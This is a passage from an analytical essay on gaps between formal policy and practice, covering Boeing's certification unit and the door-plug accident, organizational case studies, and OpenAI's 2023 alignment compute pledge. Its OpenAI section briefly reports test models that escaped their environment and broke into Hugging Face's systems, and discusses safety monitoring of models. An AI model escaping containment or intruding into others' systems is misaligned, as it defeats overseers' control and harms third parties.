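Boeing had changed its reporting lines after the crashes. In 2019 it decided that all engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer under the chief engineer, and separated the administration of the delegated unit from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson, a neutral third party to whom unit members can take concerns.

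The panel thought the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but found that Boeing had not fully carried it out. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". The written procedures the panel reviewed still referred to the previous structure.

Even a working reporting line would have left some of the old pressure in place. The panel said that retaliation could still occur through salaries and furlough ranking, which affects whom the company sends home when it cuts back. Boeing audits each year how its engineers in the unit have used their FAA authority, and the company supervisors who influence their pay and careers took part in those audits. A new supervisor does not make a unit member independent if the old one still influences the next pay rise, just as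 high rank and pay did not guarantee that a bank's chief risk officer was independent.

Some unit members told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently, or that they had received new assignments they had not asked for. Others, including employees outside the unit, hesitated to discuss compliance with one another in case the conversation counted as interference. The rule against interference was meant to protect independence, but it also made some useful technical discussion harder.

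Employees elsewhere in the company had similar fears. A manager who decided on pay and discipline could also investigate a safety report about their own part of the organization. In 2019 Boeing had opened Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, but employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Telling a good manager may work well, but the panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved such reports, and employees often did not learn the outcome.

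The report gives no count of retaliation cases. A count would not show how much information the FAA was missing, because fear can keep people quiet even if retaliation is rare. Boeing could have measured whether its new protections worked, but it gave the panel no measurements when asked.

Boeing said it supported the panel's work and had "more work to do" on its safety culture, according to the New York Times' *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report*. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its September 2024 document, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The agency said it was tracking the completion of each one.

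### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some versions of the airplane have an exit. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The accident provides a check on the panel's findings because investigators could trace one safety procedure to the factory floor.

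The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate the industry, reported its findings in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed four bolts to open the door plug so that others could repair rivets next to it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record listing the work and inspections needed to restore the plug. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug after workers closed it, and the airplane left the factory without the bolts. No one with experience of opening or closing door plugs was on duty at the time, and nobody said they knew who had opened this one. Investigators said that even one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*.

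Boeing's problems with this procedure had been documented for at least ten years. The NTSB found the instructions unclear and hard to use, and the on-the-job training insufficient. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrections, but they did not work. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and said that the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning had contributed.

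A safety management system is supposed to reveal patterns like ten years of trouble with one procedure, but Boeing's did not identify the risk. The NTSB described the system as still under development when workers built the airplane, although the FAA had accepted it in 2020. This supports the panel's view that the system had not reached much of the daily work. The mistake happened during production, so the case is not evidence about the independence of the unit members who approve designs.

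Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that such an accident happens only "when there are multiple system failures" (OPB, 2025). She also said that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many improvements but had more to do. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, said that Boeing and the previous administration had taken "their eye off the ball" (CBS News).

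### Fines, production limits and restored powers

The FAA sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including the door-plug accident, according to Fortune (2025). That is small for a company whose gross profit had reached nearly $20 billion in 2018. A limit on production probably gave Boeing a stronger reason to change, because its finances depend on delivering more airplanes. After the accident, the FAA capped output of the 737 MAX. Ortberg told a hearing in April 2025 that Boeing would not increase production until its performance showed that the production system was stable. The cap was still 38 a month that September, according to Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing's self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025). The FAA raised it to 42 in October.

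The FAA had also taken back Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual finished airplane is safe to operate and are separate from approval of the design. It withdrew this power for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems (FAA, 2026). Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) instead presents the loss as a result of the door-plug accident, which happened later. Boeing kept its wider authorization, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

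From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes in alternating weeks. Over the next eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and it let Boeing issue the certificates for all of these airplanes again from 20 July 2026. The agency said it would keep inspecting and auditing Boeing and would monitor the company's safety management system and safety culture. FAA inspectors could then spend more time looking for risks earlier in production.

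Alternating weeks allowed a sensible comparison, because the same factories built the airplanes no matter who signed the certificate. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, the results might have differed. But the FAA's announcement includes no figures, and Boeing's staff knew the agency was comparing their work with its own. Short and Toffel found that industrial plants kept their promises better under close surveillance, so the results may not last if the FAA watches less closely.

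Changing who signs the certificate also seems to have limited value. In 2020 the FAA decided to issue the certificates for all new 737 MAX airplanes itself, after reviewing each one in person, and it was still doing so when the airplane without the bolts left the factory. This supports the agency's case for moving inspectors to earlier stages of production, where they might see a part removed without a record. The eight-month comparison did not test the unit's approval of new designs, where the trouble with MCAS began.

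## Formal rules that later became real practice

Boeing's safety management system had still not reached much of the daily work years after the FAA accepted it. But researchers who studied a single organization over several years have seen recoupling, where formal rules become real practice. In a government agency, believers in a rule gradually replaced the officials who had ignored it. In a school, a new principal enforced rules that had existed mainly on paper. A later comparison of four large companies looked at a different mechanism, in which a company finds out what its rules achieve and changes them accordingly.

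### How an agency came to follow its own budget policy

András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a case study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal policy of basing its budgets on systematic calculation. Senior officials who had learned their work under communism did not believe in this method. They continued to allocate money at their own discretion, and the agency produced the required calculations for show.

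The agency hired people with suitable training to do those calculations. Their job was to make the budget look rational, but they tended to think it should actually be rational. As older officials left and the newcomers gained influence, the agency began to budget as its policy had always prescribed.

The change required both turnover and conviction. Turnover would have made little difference if the agency had filled the vacancies with people who shared the old officials' views. The newcomers had already believed in the policy when they were junior, but they lacked the authority to make anyone follow it.

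If this account is right, the way an organization staffs a structure it adopts for show affects whether that structure later becomes real practice. An agency that had bought its calculations from outside consultants, or had hired specialists into a separate office from which nobody moved into management, would have had the same paperwork but no believers in line for promotion. These are inferences from one agency, and Tilcsik's study cannot show how often specialists in such positions rise or how often they give up and leave.

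The specialists who kept equal employment programmes going in American companies may not have got managers to use them. The budget specialists had an advantage because their calculations bore directly on a decision the agency had to make every year. Once the people in charge accepted the method, the specialists' work became part of the agency's work without any further step.

### A principal who enforced accountability

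A superior can get a rule followed without waiting for a generation of officials to retire. Tim Hallett observed this during two years of ethnographic research in an urban elementary school in the United States, which he reported in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010).

The school was formally committed to accountability, but teachers largely ran their classrooms as they saw fit, an arrangement Meyer and Rowan had described in schools in the 1970s. A new principal then took accountability literally and began to monitor teachers, expecting their work to match the official standards. Classroom practice became closely tied to the rules, and the teachers called the result "turmoil".

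The turmoil came from uncertainty as well as extra work. Teachers had known what their principal expected and what they could decide for themselves, and enforcement took that certainty away. They also came to remember the earlier years, when nobody had checked much, as a time of good order, and they used that account to argue against the new principal.

Their changed memory makes it harder to evaluate a reform by asking the staff. Teachers who dislike a new rule may overrate the old arrangement, and the principal who introduced the rule has as much reason to underrate it. A fair comparison would need records from before the change.

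Meyer and Rowan warned that inspection lowers morale, and Hallett's study of one school suggests that the damage can be serious even when the person inspecting has a legitimate aim. Because it had no comparison school, the study does not show whether the pupils learned more or whether a more tactful principal could have enforced the same rules with less conflict.

Enforcement seems to work faster than staff turnover, but it leaves the staff's beliefs unchanged or turns them against the rule. Its effect may therefore last only as long as the person enforcing the rule stays. In the agency, by contrast, the people who had come to run the budget would probably have resisted a return to the old method.

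### Compliance for the day of the evaluation

Other principals have protected their teachers from accountability rules instead of enforcing them. Duncan examined how principals carry out state-required teacher evaluations. Because the evaluations cause teachers stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show", and sometimes help them do it. The teacher follows the district's teaching policy during the formal evaluation but teaches differently on ordinary days.

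Duncan treats this as a new form of ceremonial conformity and calls it "instantiated recoupling", because practice does match policy during the evaluation. An evaluator who watches such a lesson sees real teaching that meets the standard but cannot tell how unusual that teaching is.

Whether an outside rule changes daily work thus depends on the immediate superior. The state can require evaluations, but the principal decides whether they affect normal teaching, and a principal who has to keep good teachers may accept staged lessons to avoid turmoil. This does not require cynicism, since the principal is looking after the staff and the teachers may sincerely think their usual methods suit their pupils better.

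Industrial plants kept their promises better when regulators watched them closely. But closer inspection might not help if everyone knows when it will happen, because an inspector who attends a scheduled demonstration learns something different from one who arrives unannounced or examines records from the whole year.

### When the procedure takes over the work

Following a rule every day can also harm an organization. In an aid organization in Sri Lanka, an accounting ritual gradually came to dominate the work. Practice came to match policy, which is usually defined as successful recoupling, but the social mission suffered. Someone who checked only whether staff followed the procedure would have recorded an improvement.

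This case also covers only one organization, but it shows why recoupling should not count as a success in itself. The organization brought its practice into line with its policy, but this created a gap between means and ends. Staff who spend time accounting for their work have less time to do it, and they may come to prefer projects that are easy to account for.

Dick and Coule found in 2020 that charities were more likely to achieve their aims when they could justify not complying with methods that outsiders approved of but that did not work. For example, a charity that can explain to a funder why it dropped a useless report is better off than one that must write the report or lose its funding.

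Large companies have the same difficulty. Nestlé made a substantial effort to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including local training. According to a 2022 assessment by the Fair Labor Association, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms many years later. Turnover or enforcement would not obviously help in such a case, because the company was already doing what its policy required.

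### Four companies that followed their policies with different results

In *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues asked why some companies achieve the aims of their social responsibility policies while others carry out the policies without much effect. They compared four companies under pseudonyms: two mining companies (SouthMining and NorthMining), a water utility (WaterCo) and a tobacco company (TobaCo). Each was among the five largest in its industry by market share and was founded in the early 1900s or earlier. They conducted 81 interviews, almost all with managers, and collected 70 reports, newspaper articles and web posts.

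The four companies faced broadly similar outside pressure. Managers at all four mentioned regulation most often as the outside factor that shaped their policies, followed by demands from society and then the example of other companies. The researchers concluded that factors inside the companies probably explained the different results, although they could not rule out differences within each kind of pressure.

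The researchers identified 13 projects that a company had clearly carried out and whose results they could judge. They compared managers' views of each project with those of its intended beneficiaries, relying partly on newspapers and on organizations that spoke for the beneficiaries. On three projects, the managers reported success and the beneficiaries did not. The researchers counted these as failures because managers tend to be optimistic about their own projects.

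The first two rows of the table count projects. The other rows count the interviewees who expressed each view.

| | SouthMining | WaterCo | NorthMining | TobaCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that achieved their aim, in the researchers' judgement | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Projects that achieved their aim, in managers' judgement | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ordinary departments play a critical role | 12 of 22 | 9 of 21 | 6 of 17 | 3 of 16 |
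| Lower-level managers play a critical role | 8 of 22 | 5 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Social responsibility increases profits | 7 of 23 | 5 of 22 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Social responsibility reduces risk | 2 of 23 | 2 of 22 | 10 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

SouthMining and WaterCo did better and involved more people. At the other two companies, a specialist department or a central committee did most of the work.

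### Learning what works in each place

Athanasopoulou and colleagues call the approach of the two more successful companies "experimental". Local managers learned about conditions around their own site, changed the company's practices to suit them, and could then learn from the change. SouthMining, for example, made AIDS drugs widely available to its employees in one African country and then closely monitored how many took up treatment.

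The experiments were informal. Nobody assigned villages at random to different programmes, and headquarters often did not know everything that local managers were trying. One finance manager at SouthMining admitted that the many local initiatives did not always form a consistent policy. The company accepted this because it thought rules made for one place would not fit another.

NorthMining and TobaCo aimed for consistency instead. Senior managers set standards and passed them down, and staff sent information up mainly so that the company could report on its work and reassure outsiders. NorthMining required its businesses to have accredited ISO 14000 environmental management systems, and it audited them. TobaCo wanted its principles of responsible business included in everyone's job objectives.

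These two companies were doing well by the standards of many earlier studies. Crilly and colleagues had measured practice rather than its results, so they might have counted TobaCo among the companies that did what they said they would.

Such a study would have missed the harm in NorthMining's worst case. The company formed a partnership with local authorities in a developing country so that people living near a mine would benefit economically. The authorities were corrupt, and most of the tax money left the region. Residents occupied the mine, the government sent troops, and many people were killed. The head of NorthMining's legal department said, "we obeyed all the laws, we paid all the taxes", and acknowledged that the company had caused, in effect, a civil war.

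NorthMining would have learned more by asking where the money went than by checking again whether it had paid. TobaCo had a similar problem on a smaller scale. It set up a foundation to eliminate child labour in tobacco farming. The foundation relied on general provisions against child labour and the same modest measures everywhere, such as building schools. According to a research paper that Athanasopoulou and colleagues consulted, the foundation did not set targets for each region, so it had little to compare its results with.

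A superior can enforce a rule by checking whether people follow it, without knowing whether it works. Feedback requires someone who looks at the results and has permission to change the rule. Stål and Corvellec, in a 2022 study of why ineffective practices persist, suggest why companies often lack such a person. If one department carries out a practice and the effects appear in another, managers may not notice that it is failing. If the promised results always lie in the future, managers can notice that they are missing and still think nothing is wrong.

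### Why managers need room to admit failure

The companies also differed in what they expected to gain. At SouthMining and WaterCo, some managers assumed that social responsibility would pay in the long run. Managers at NorthMining and TobaCo talked mostly about protecting the company's reputation and its relations with regulators. Athanasopoulou and colleagues argue that managers who are confident about profit have time to ask whether a project is helping anyone, because they do not have to keep proving that it is profitable. Managers who must show that the company is under control have a reason to collect good news.

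This fits Crilly and colleagues' finding that managers at the companies they described as "faking it" treated social responsibility as a way to limit risk. Even at SouthMining and WaterCo, only 12 of the 45 interviewees said that social responsibility increases profits. The contrast is stronger for risk, which 17 of 36 managers mentioned at the other two companies, compared with 4 of 45 at SouthMining and WaterCo.

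Cause and effect could also be reversed, with managers' experiences shaping their views. A manager whose community projects have gone well has good reason to think they help the business, and one who has seen residents occupy a mine will naturally think about risk.

It is less clear how a company without such confidence could create it. The researchers advise companies to make clear that the firm as a whole, not each employee, must prove that social responsibility pays. They also suggest linking executives' pay to environmental and social results. That would make executives care about results, but would also give them a reason to hide failures, unless someone else measured the results.

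### How much the four companies can show

The gap between the two pairs depends partly on who judges success. The researchers counted five of seven projects as successes at SouthMining and WaterCo, compared with one of six at NorthMining and TobaCo. If managers' opinions had decided, the figures would have been six of seven and three of six, and TobaCo would have matched WaterCo. Giving more weight to beneficiaries is sensible, but with only 13 projects, reclassifying two or three makes a large difference.

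Some of the judgements are also loosely supported. SouthMining's AIDS programme was supposed to improve health in local communities, but the main figures in its favour cover only the company's own HIV-positive workers. About 86 percent of them registered within three years, and nearly half of those who registered started treatment. (The researchers altered published numbers by up to 10 percent to keep the companies anonymous.) These figures do not show how the wider community fared. For WaterCo's community programmes, the evidence from outside the company included favourable magazine coverage of its work to clean a polluted river.

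The researchers saw that the companies' results differed, then searched the interviews for an explanation. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but they cannot test it on the same four companies. The interviewers had not planned to ask about knowledge, because its importance became clear only after the interviews were over. The researchers also did not follow each project from beginning to end, so they could not watch a local manager discover a failure, change the project and get a better result.

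The exceptions give the theory some support. NorthMining's one success was a project that provided services to communities, and the people running it had learned a good deal about local conditions. The people involved in the two failures at SouthMining and WaterCo had not. Local practice therefore predicted the result better than the company's general approach did, although the same researchers judged both the practice and the result.

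Both failures concerned a company's main operations, while most of the successes were programmes alongside those operations, such as health care, community work and partnerships with charities. One failure was SouthMining's whistle-blowing programme, which was meant to make its mines safer. Managers thought it had worked, but the evidence from the workers' side was negative. The other was WaterCo's sewage treatment, which even managers thought had failed to deliver good water quality or protect the environment.

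Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and NorthMining and TobaCo also failed at community and conservation projects. Still, an approach that helps a mining company support a local school may be harder to apply to the mine itself, where changes can interrupt production.

Time may also matter. A 2022 statistical study by Olsen and colleagues found that means–ends decoupling was less likely in companies with higher-quality and longer-standing policies, and in companies that took part in voluntary international initiatives. The finding on older policies could reflect gradual learning. It could also have a simpler explanation, that companies drop policies that do not work, so the old ones still in force are the better ones.

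### What outsiders can check

An outside evaluator can check whether a company's sites match its written standard much more easily than whether local managers learn from their results, because the knowledge those managers use is specific to the place and seldom appears in a report. Athanasopoulou and colleagues therefore doubt that ratings of companies' social responsibility are a good measure of its effects. A rating agency could easily have preferred NorthMining, which had audits and mandatory standards, to SouthMining, which had trouble describing everything it did.

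They recommend that evaluators instead ask who collected the information in the report, who has the authority to change a local practice, and what the company has learned from a project that failed. These questions are harder to answer with a policy document, but a company could learn to rehearse its answers, as teachers rehearse a lesson for an evaluation. Asking for an example of a practice the company abandoned, and the results that led it to do so, would give evaluators something to verify.

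The researchers also argue that incentives and monitoring can get employees to carry out a policy but are less useful for making it effective, because employees need freedom to vary what they do. To make the policy effective, they think a company has to rely more on shared values. Judging by Hallett's school, this may be difficult after a period of strict enforcement, because teachers who feel watched are unlikely to volunteer that an official method is failing.

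Freedom to adapt is not enough by itself, since the companies that Crilly and colleagues described as "muddling through" had it too. According to Athanasopoulou and colleagues, SouthMining's local managers also paid attention to what happened afterwards.

Athanasopoulou and colleagues accept that uniform safety measures can reduce some of the worst harm, such as pollution accidents, and they recommend experiments mainly for companies that want to go further. It makes sense to separate the two because a local manager who changes a community programme can learn within months whether people use it, but rare accidents give no such feedback. If workers in an aircraft factory skip a removal record and nothing happens, they come to see the record as unnecessary.

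## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to alignment

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to research on controlling future AI systems. The promise was a voluntary version of a safety research floor, a minimum share of resources reserved for safety research. Checking whether a company has provided a promised amount should be easier than checking whether managers learn from their results. But outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, partly because the wording allows several ways of counting the compute.

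### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post announcing a new research team to be led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team aimed to solve this problem within four years for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The plan depended on the compute because the team intended to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work.

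OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways. At the top of the post, it announced the team and said it was dedicating 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it said the compute would go to solving superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". There it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute.

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI already had a claim to in July 2023. That amount is uncertain because it might include only the chips then in use or also chips that suppliers had agreed to provide later. The phrase "over the next four years" could refer either to when OpenAI would use the compute or to the period its contracts covered. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which suggests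 the second meaning. Leike left out the qualification when he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

### How far the readings differ

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its capacity then doubled every year. (The doubling is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's growth.) Over four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total. If the pledge provides a fixed $q$ units a year, its share of OpenAI's compute in year $t$ is

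$$s_t = \frac{q}{100 \times 2^{\,t-1}}$$

If alignment receives 20 units of compute a year, its share falls from 20 percent in the first year to 10, 5 and finally 2.5 percent. The table compares this reading of the pledge with others.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in years 1 to 4 | Total units | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 300 | 20% |
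| 20% of the 2023 capacity each year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity each year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% or 2% of the 2023 capacity at first, most of it in year 4 | 1, 2, 2, 15 | 20 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading implies 15 times as much compute as the least generous ones. The announcement does not support that reading, but a casual reader could easily come away with it. The other three readings are based on *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), an exclusive report for Fortune. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20 percent, and that the team never learned which of these readings applied.

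Delay greatly reduces the share of OpenAI's compute needed to meet the pledge. In this example, OpenAI could provide nothing for three years, then deliver all 20 units in the fourth using only 2.5 percent of that year's compute. Under the last reading in the table, nobody could show until the four years end in July 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise. But the team had only four years to solve the problem, so compute that arrived in the fourth year would have come too late for most of its experiments.

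### What the team reportedly received

Kahn spoke to about six anonymous people familiar with the team. They said it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had to compete for a share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Between those reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but senior executives routinely rejected the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although it did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful AI model supervised a more powerful one.

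Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His posts are the main evidence on the record. They confirm a shortage, but he did not give a figure or say that OpenAI broke the pledge.

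The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticized it, though Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and that he had not known about it. The sources may also have sympathized with a team that had lost an internal fight over resources. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, so the account does not include its executives' reasons for refusing the extra compute.

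According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not say where the magazine got the figure. The magazine may have spoken to some of the same people Kahn did, so the two reports may not be independent.

It is also unclear what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled by the spring of 2024, 2 percent of the new total would be 4 percent of the July 2023 capacity. That is far below 20 percent but close to the 5 percent a year that one reading of the pledge implies. The team's share of computing power also depends on the age of its hardware. If the team had 2 percent of the chips and everyone else's chips were three times as fast, the team would have had about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

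Kahn's report does not quite prove its headline claim that OpenAI never delivered, because the team existed for less than a year and the company had given itself four years. The rejected requests are better evidence than the total, because they suggest that the team had uses for more compute at the time and that the pledge gave it no priority when managers divided up the chips. If OpenAI meant to deliver later, it seems not to have told the people who were planning the research.

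### OpenAI's reply

In the summer of 2024, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company continued to uphold the commitment (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). He wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not just for one team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated the point the next day in a post on X (NDTV, 2024).

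Over the year, the wording had changed in two respects:

| | Which compute | For what work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20% of what it had "secured to date" | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | 20% of OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Kwon's reply, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% of what it "had secured" | AI safety across the company |
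| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company |

Kwon was partly right about the team. OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge did not entitle Sutskever and Leike's team to all of the compute. However, the 2023 post does not support extending the pledge to safety work in general, because OpenAI described the new team's work there as "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on other risks such as misuse and disinformation. If such work counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could have met part of its promise with work it was already doing.

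The senators had asked about OpenAI's resources as a whole. Kwon limited the pledge to compute already secured but did not point out the difference. Altman's version omits this limit, which suggests a much larger commitment. OpenAI may not have intended the confusion, but it got credit for a bigger promise than it had originally made.

The reply also did not include how much compute other teams had received. It seems unlikely that OpenAI was giving large amounts to alignment research elsewhere in the company, since that would mean the team it had called its chief bet was short of compute while other teams doing the same kind of work had plenty. There were also fewer people to use the compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were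 left. That is one former employee's estimate, and OpenAI may have classified its staff differently.

### The figures from 2026

OpenAI began to talk about safety compute again in August 2026. In July, models that it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and shifted resources towards safety. According to The Deep View, Altman told Heath that a significant amount of compute, along with researchers, had moved to alignment research and monitoring systems.

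That statement is closer to the 2023 pledge than anything in Kwon's letter, because it mentions alignment research specifically. But it uses the word "significant" instead of a number, and monitoring is a different activity from alignment research. Monitoring checks what a model does during training or use. It can prevent harm immediately without anyone learning how to align a more capable system.

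For monitoring, OpenAI did publish a figure. The new system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, and OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers. The number is the same as in the pledge, but it is a share of something else. If the monitored work makes up a fraction $c$ of OpenAI's compute before monitoring, then monitoring takes up

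$$\frac{0.2\,c}{1+0.2\,c}$$

of the new total. If the system covers 30 percent of the work, monitoring uses about 5.7 percent of all compute. Even if it covered everything, it would use only 16.7 percent. And because the cost depends on how much risky work there is to monitor, it falls when OpenAI pauses that work and rises when it trains more dangerous models. A growing monitoring bill could simply mean that OpenAI was doing more of the work that needs watching.

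Monitoring would count towards the pledge under Altman's wording, "safety efforts". Under the 2023 wording this is debatable, since OpenAI expected contributions to range from new methods to "scaling them up to deployment", which could include a monitoring system built on alignment research.

In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

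A restriction on one model freed a lot of compute, most of which went to work on other models. OpenAI sorted the chips by model, not by purpose, so the figures do not show what that work was for. A safety experiment on an older model and an attempt to make that model more capable would both appear as growth in other models. Anyone using the same data to check whether safety research received a minimum amount of compute could not tell whether the freed compute had gone to safety.

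To compare any of this with the pledge, OpenAI would have to define consistently which work counts as safety and which compute makes up the total. It would also have to specify the period and whether it is counting chips, money or calculations. Without that, even a real increase in safety compute in 2026 cannot show whether the company fell short in 2023 or has since made up for it. OpenAI's 2023 stock of compute may now be so small compared with its capacity that the August shift alone has met the literal pledge.

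### Decoupling or changed priorities

If the anonymous accounts are accurate, policy–practice decoupling best describes the team's ten months. OpenAI announced a policy, put well-known researchers in charge of it and received favourable attention, but its quarterly compute budgeting apparently did not change. Companies that announced share buybacks but bought few shares did something similar, though their purchases were public. Means–ends decoupling would mean that OpenAI supplied the compute and the research still failed, and nobody can say whether 20 percent would have been enough.

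Whether OpenAI ever intended to keep the promise is less clear. It gave the work to its chief scientist, a large commitment if the team was only for show. The lack of an agreed calculation also resembles what Crilly and colleagues called "muddling through", since managers who do not know how much compute they owe each quarter can refuse every request without deciding to break the promise. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. The allocation therefore depended on his standing in the company, which he lost in November 2023 when he voted with other board members to fire Altman and Altman returned within days.

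That episode supports another explanation, that OpenAI was sincere in July 2023 and its priorities later changed. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute problems got worse after the failed dismissal. One disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start. Both could be true, but if the shortage began immediately, a change of priorities in November cannot be the whole explanation.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI's leaders also described a different approach to safety. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in May 2024 that OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. This view is defensible, and a researcher who holds it could sincerely think that testing the next model is a better use of chips than preparing for superintelligence. Altman later told the New Yorker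 that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", as Tech Brew reports, and a company representative seemed puzzled by a request to interview researchers working on existential safety.

David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI until he resigned in 2026, argued in an essay for The Atlantic that the company's approach is weak because it fixes problems only once they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. The August shift of compute fits his description, since it followed a break-in and a worrying test result. It is hard to call the shift recoupling, because there is no sign that it was connected to the 2023 pledge.

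Changed priorities can explain why the compute went elsewhere, but not why OpenAI kept affirming the pledge when it could have withdrawn it and given its reasons. Two months after disbanding the team at the centre of the pledge, OpenAI told the senators that it was upholding the commitment, which it described broadly enough to cover its new approach. Decoupling does not require bad faith at the outset, so the gap could have begun as an honest change of plan and become decoupling once the company kept affirming the pledge in public without restoring the work.

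OpenAI could settle much of this when the four years end in July 2027. It would need to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and let an outside auditor check both figures.

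## AI companies' safety commitments, committees and responsible-AI teams

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to alignment. That same month, it and six other AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies signed on over the following year. Nobody outside OpenAI could measure the compute pledge, but researchers have scored all 16 companies on what they published about the White House promises.

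### Eight promises and thirty yes-or-no questions

The promises were voluntary and carried no penalties for breaking them. The companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model works. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

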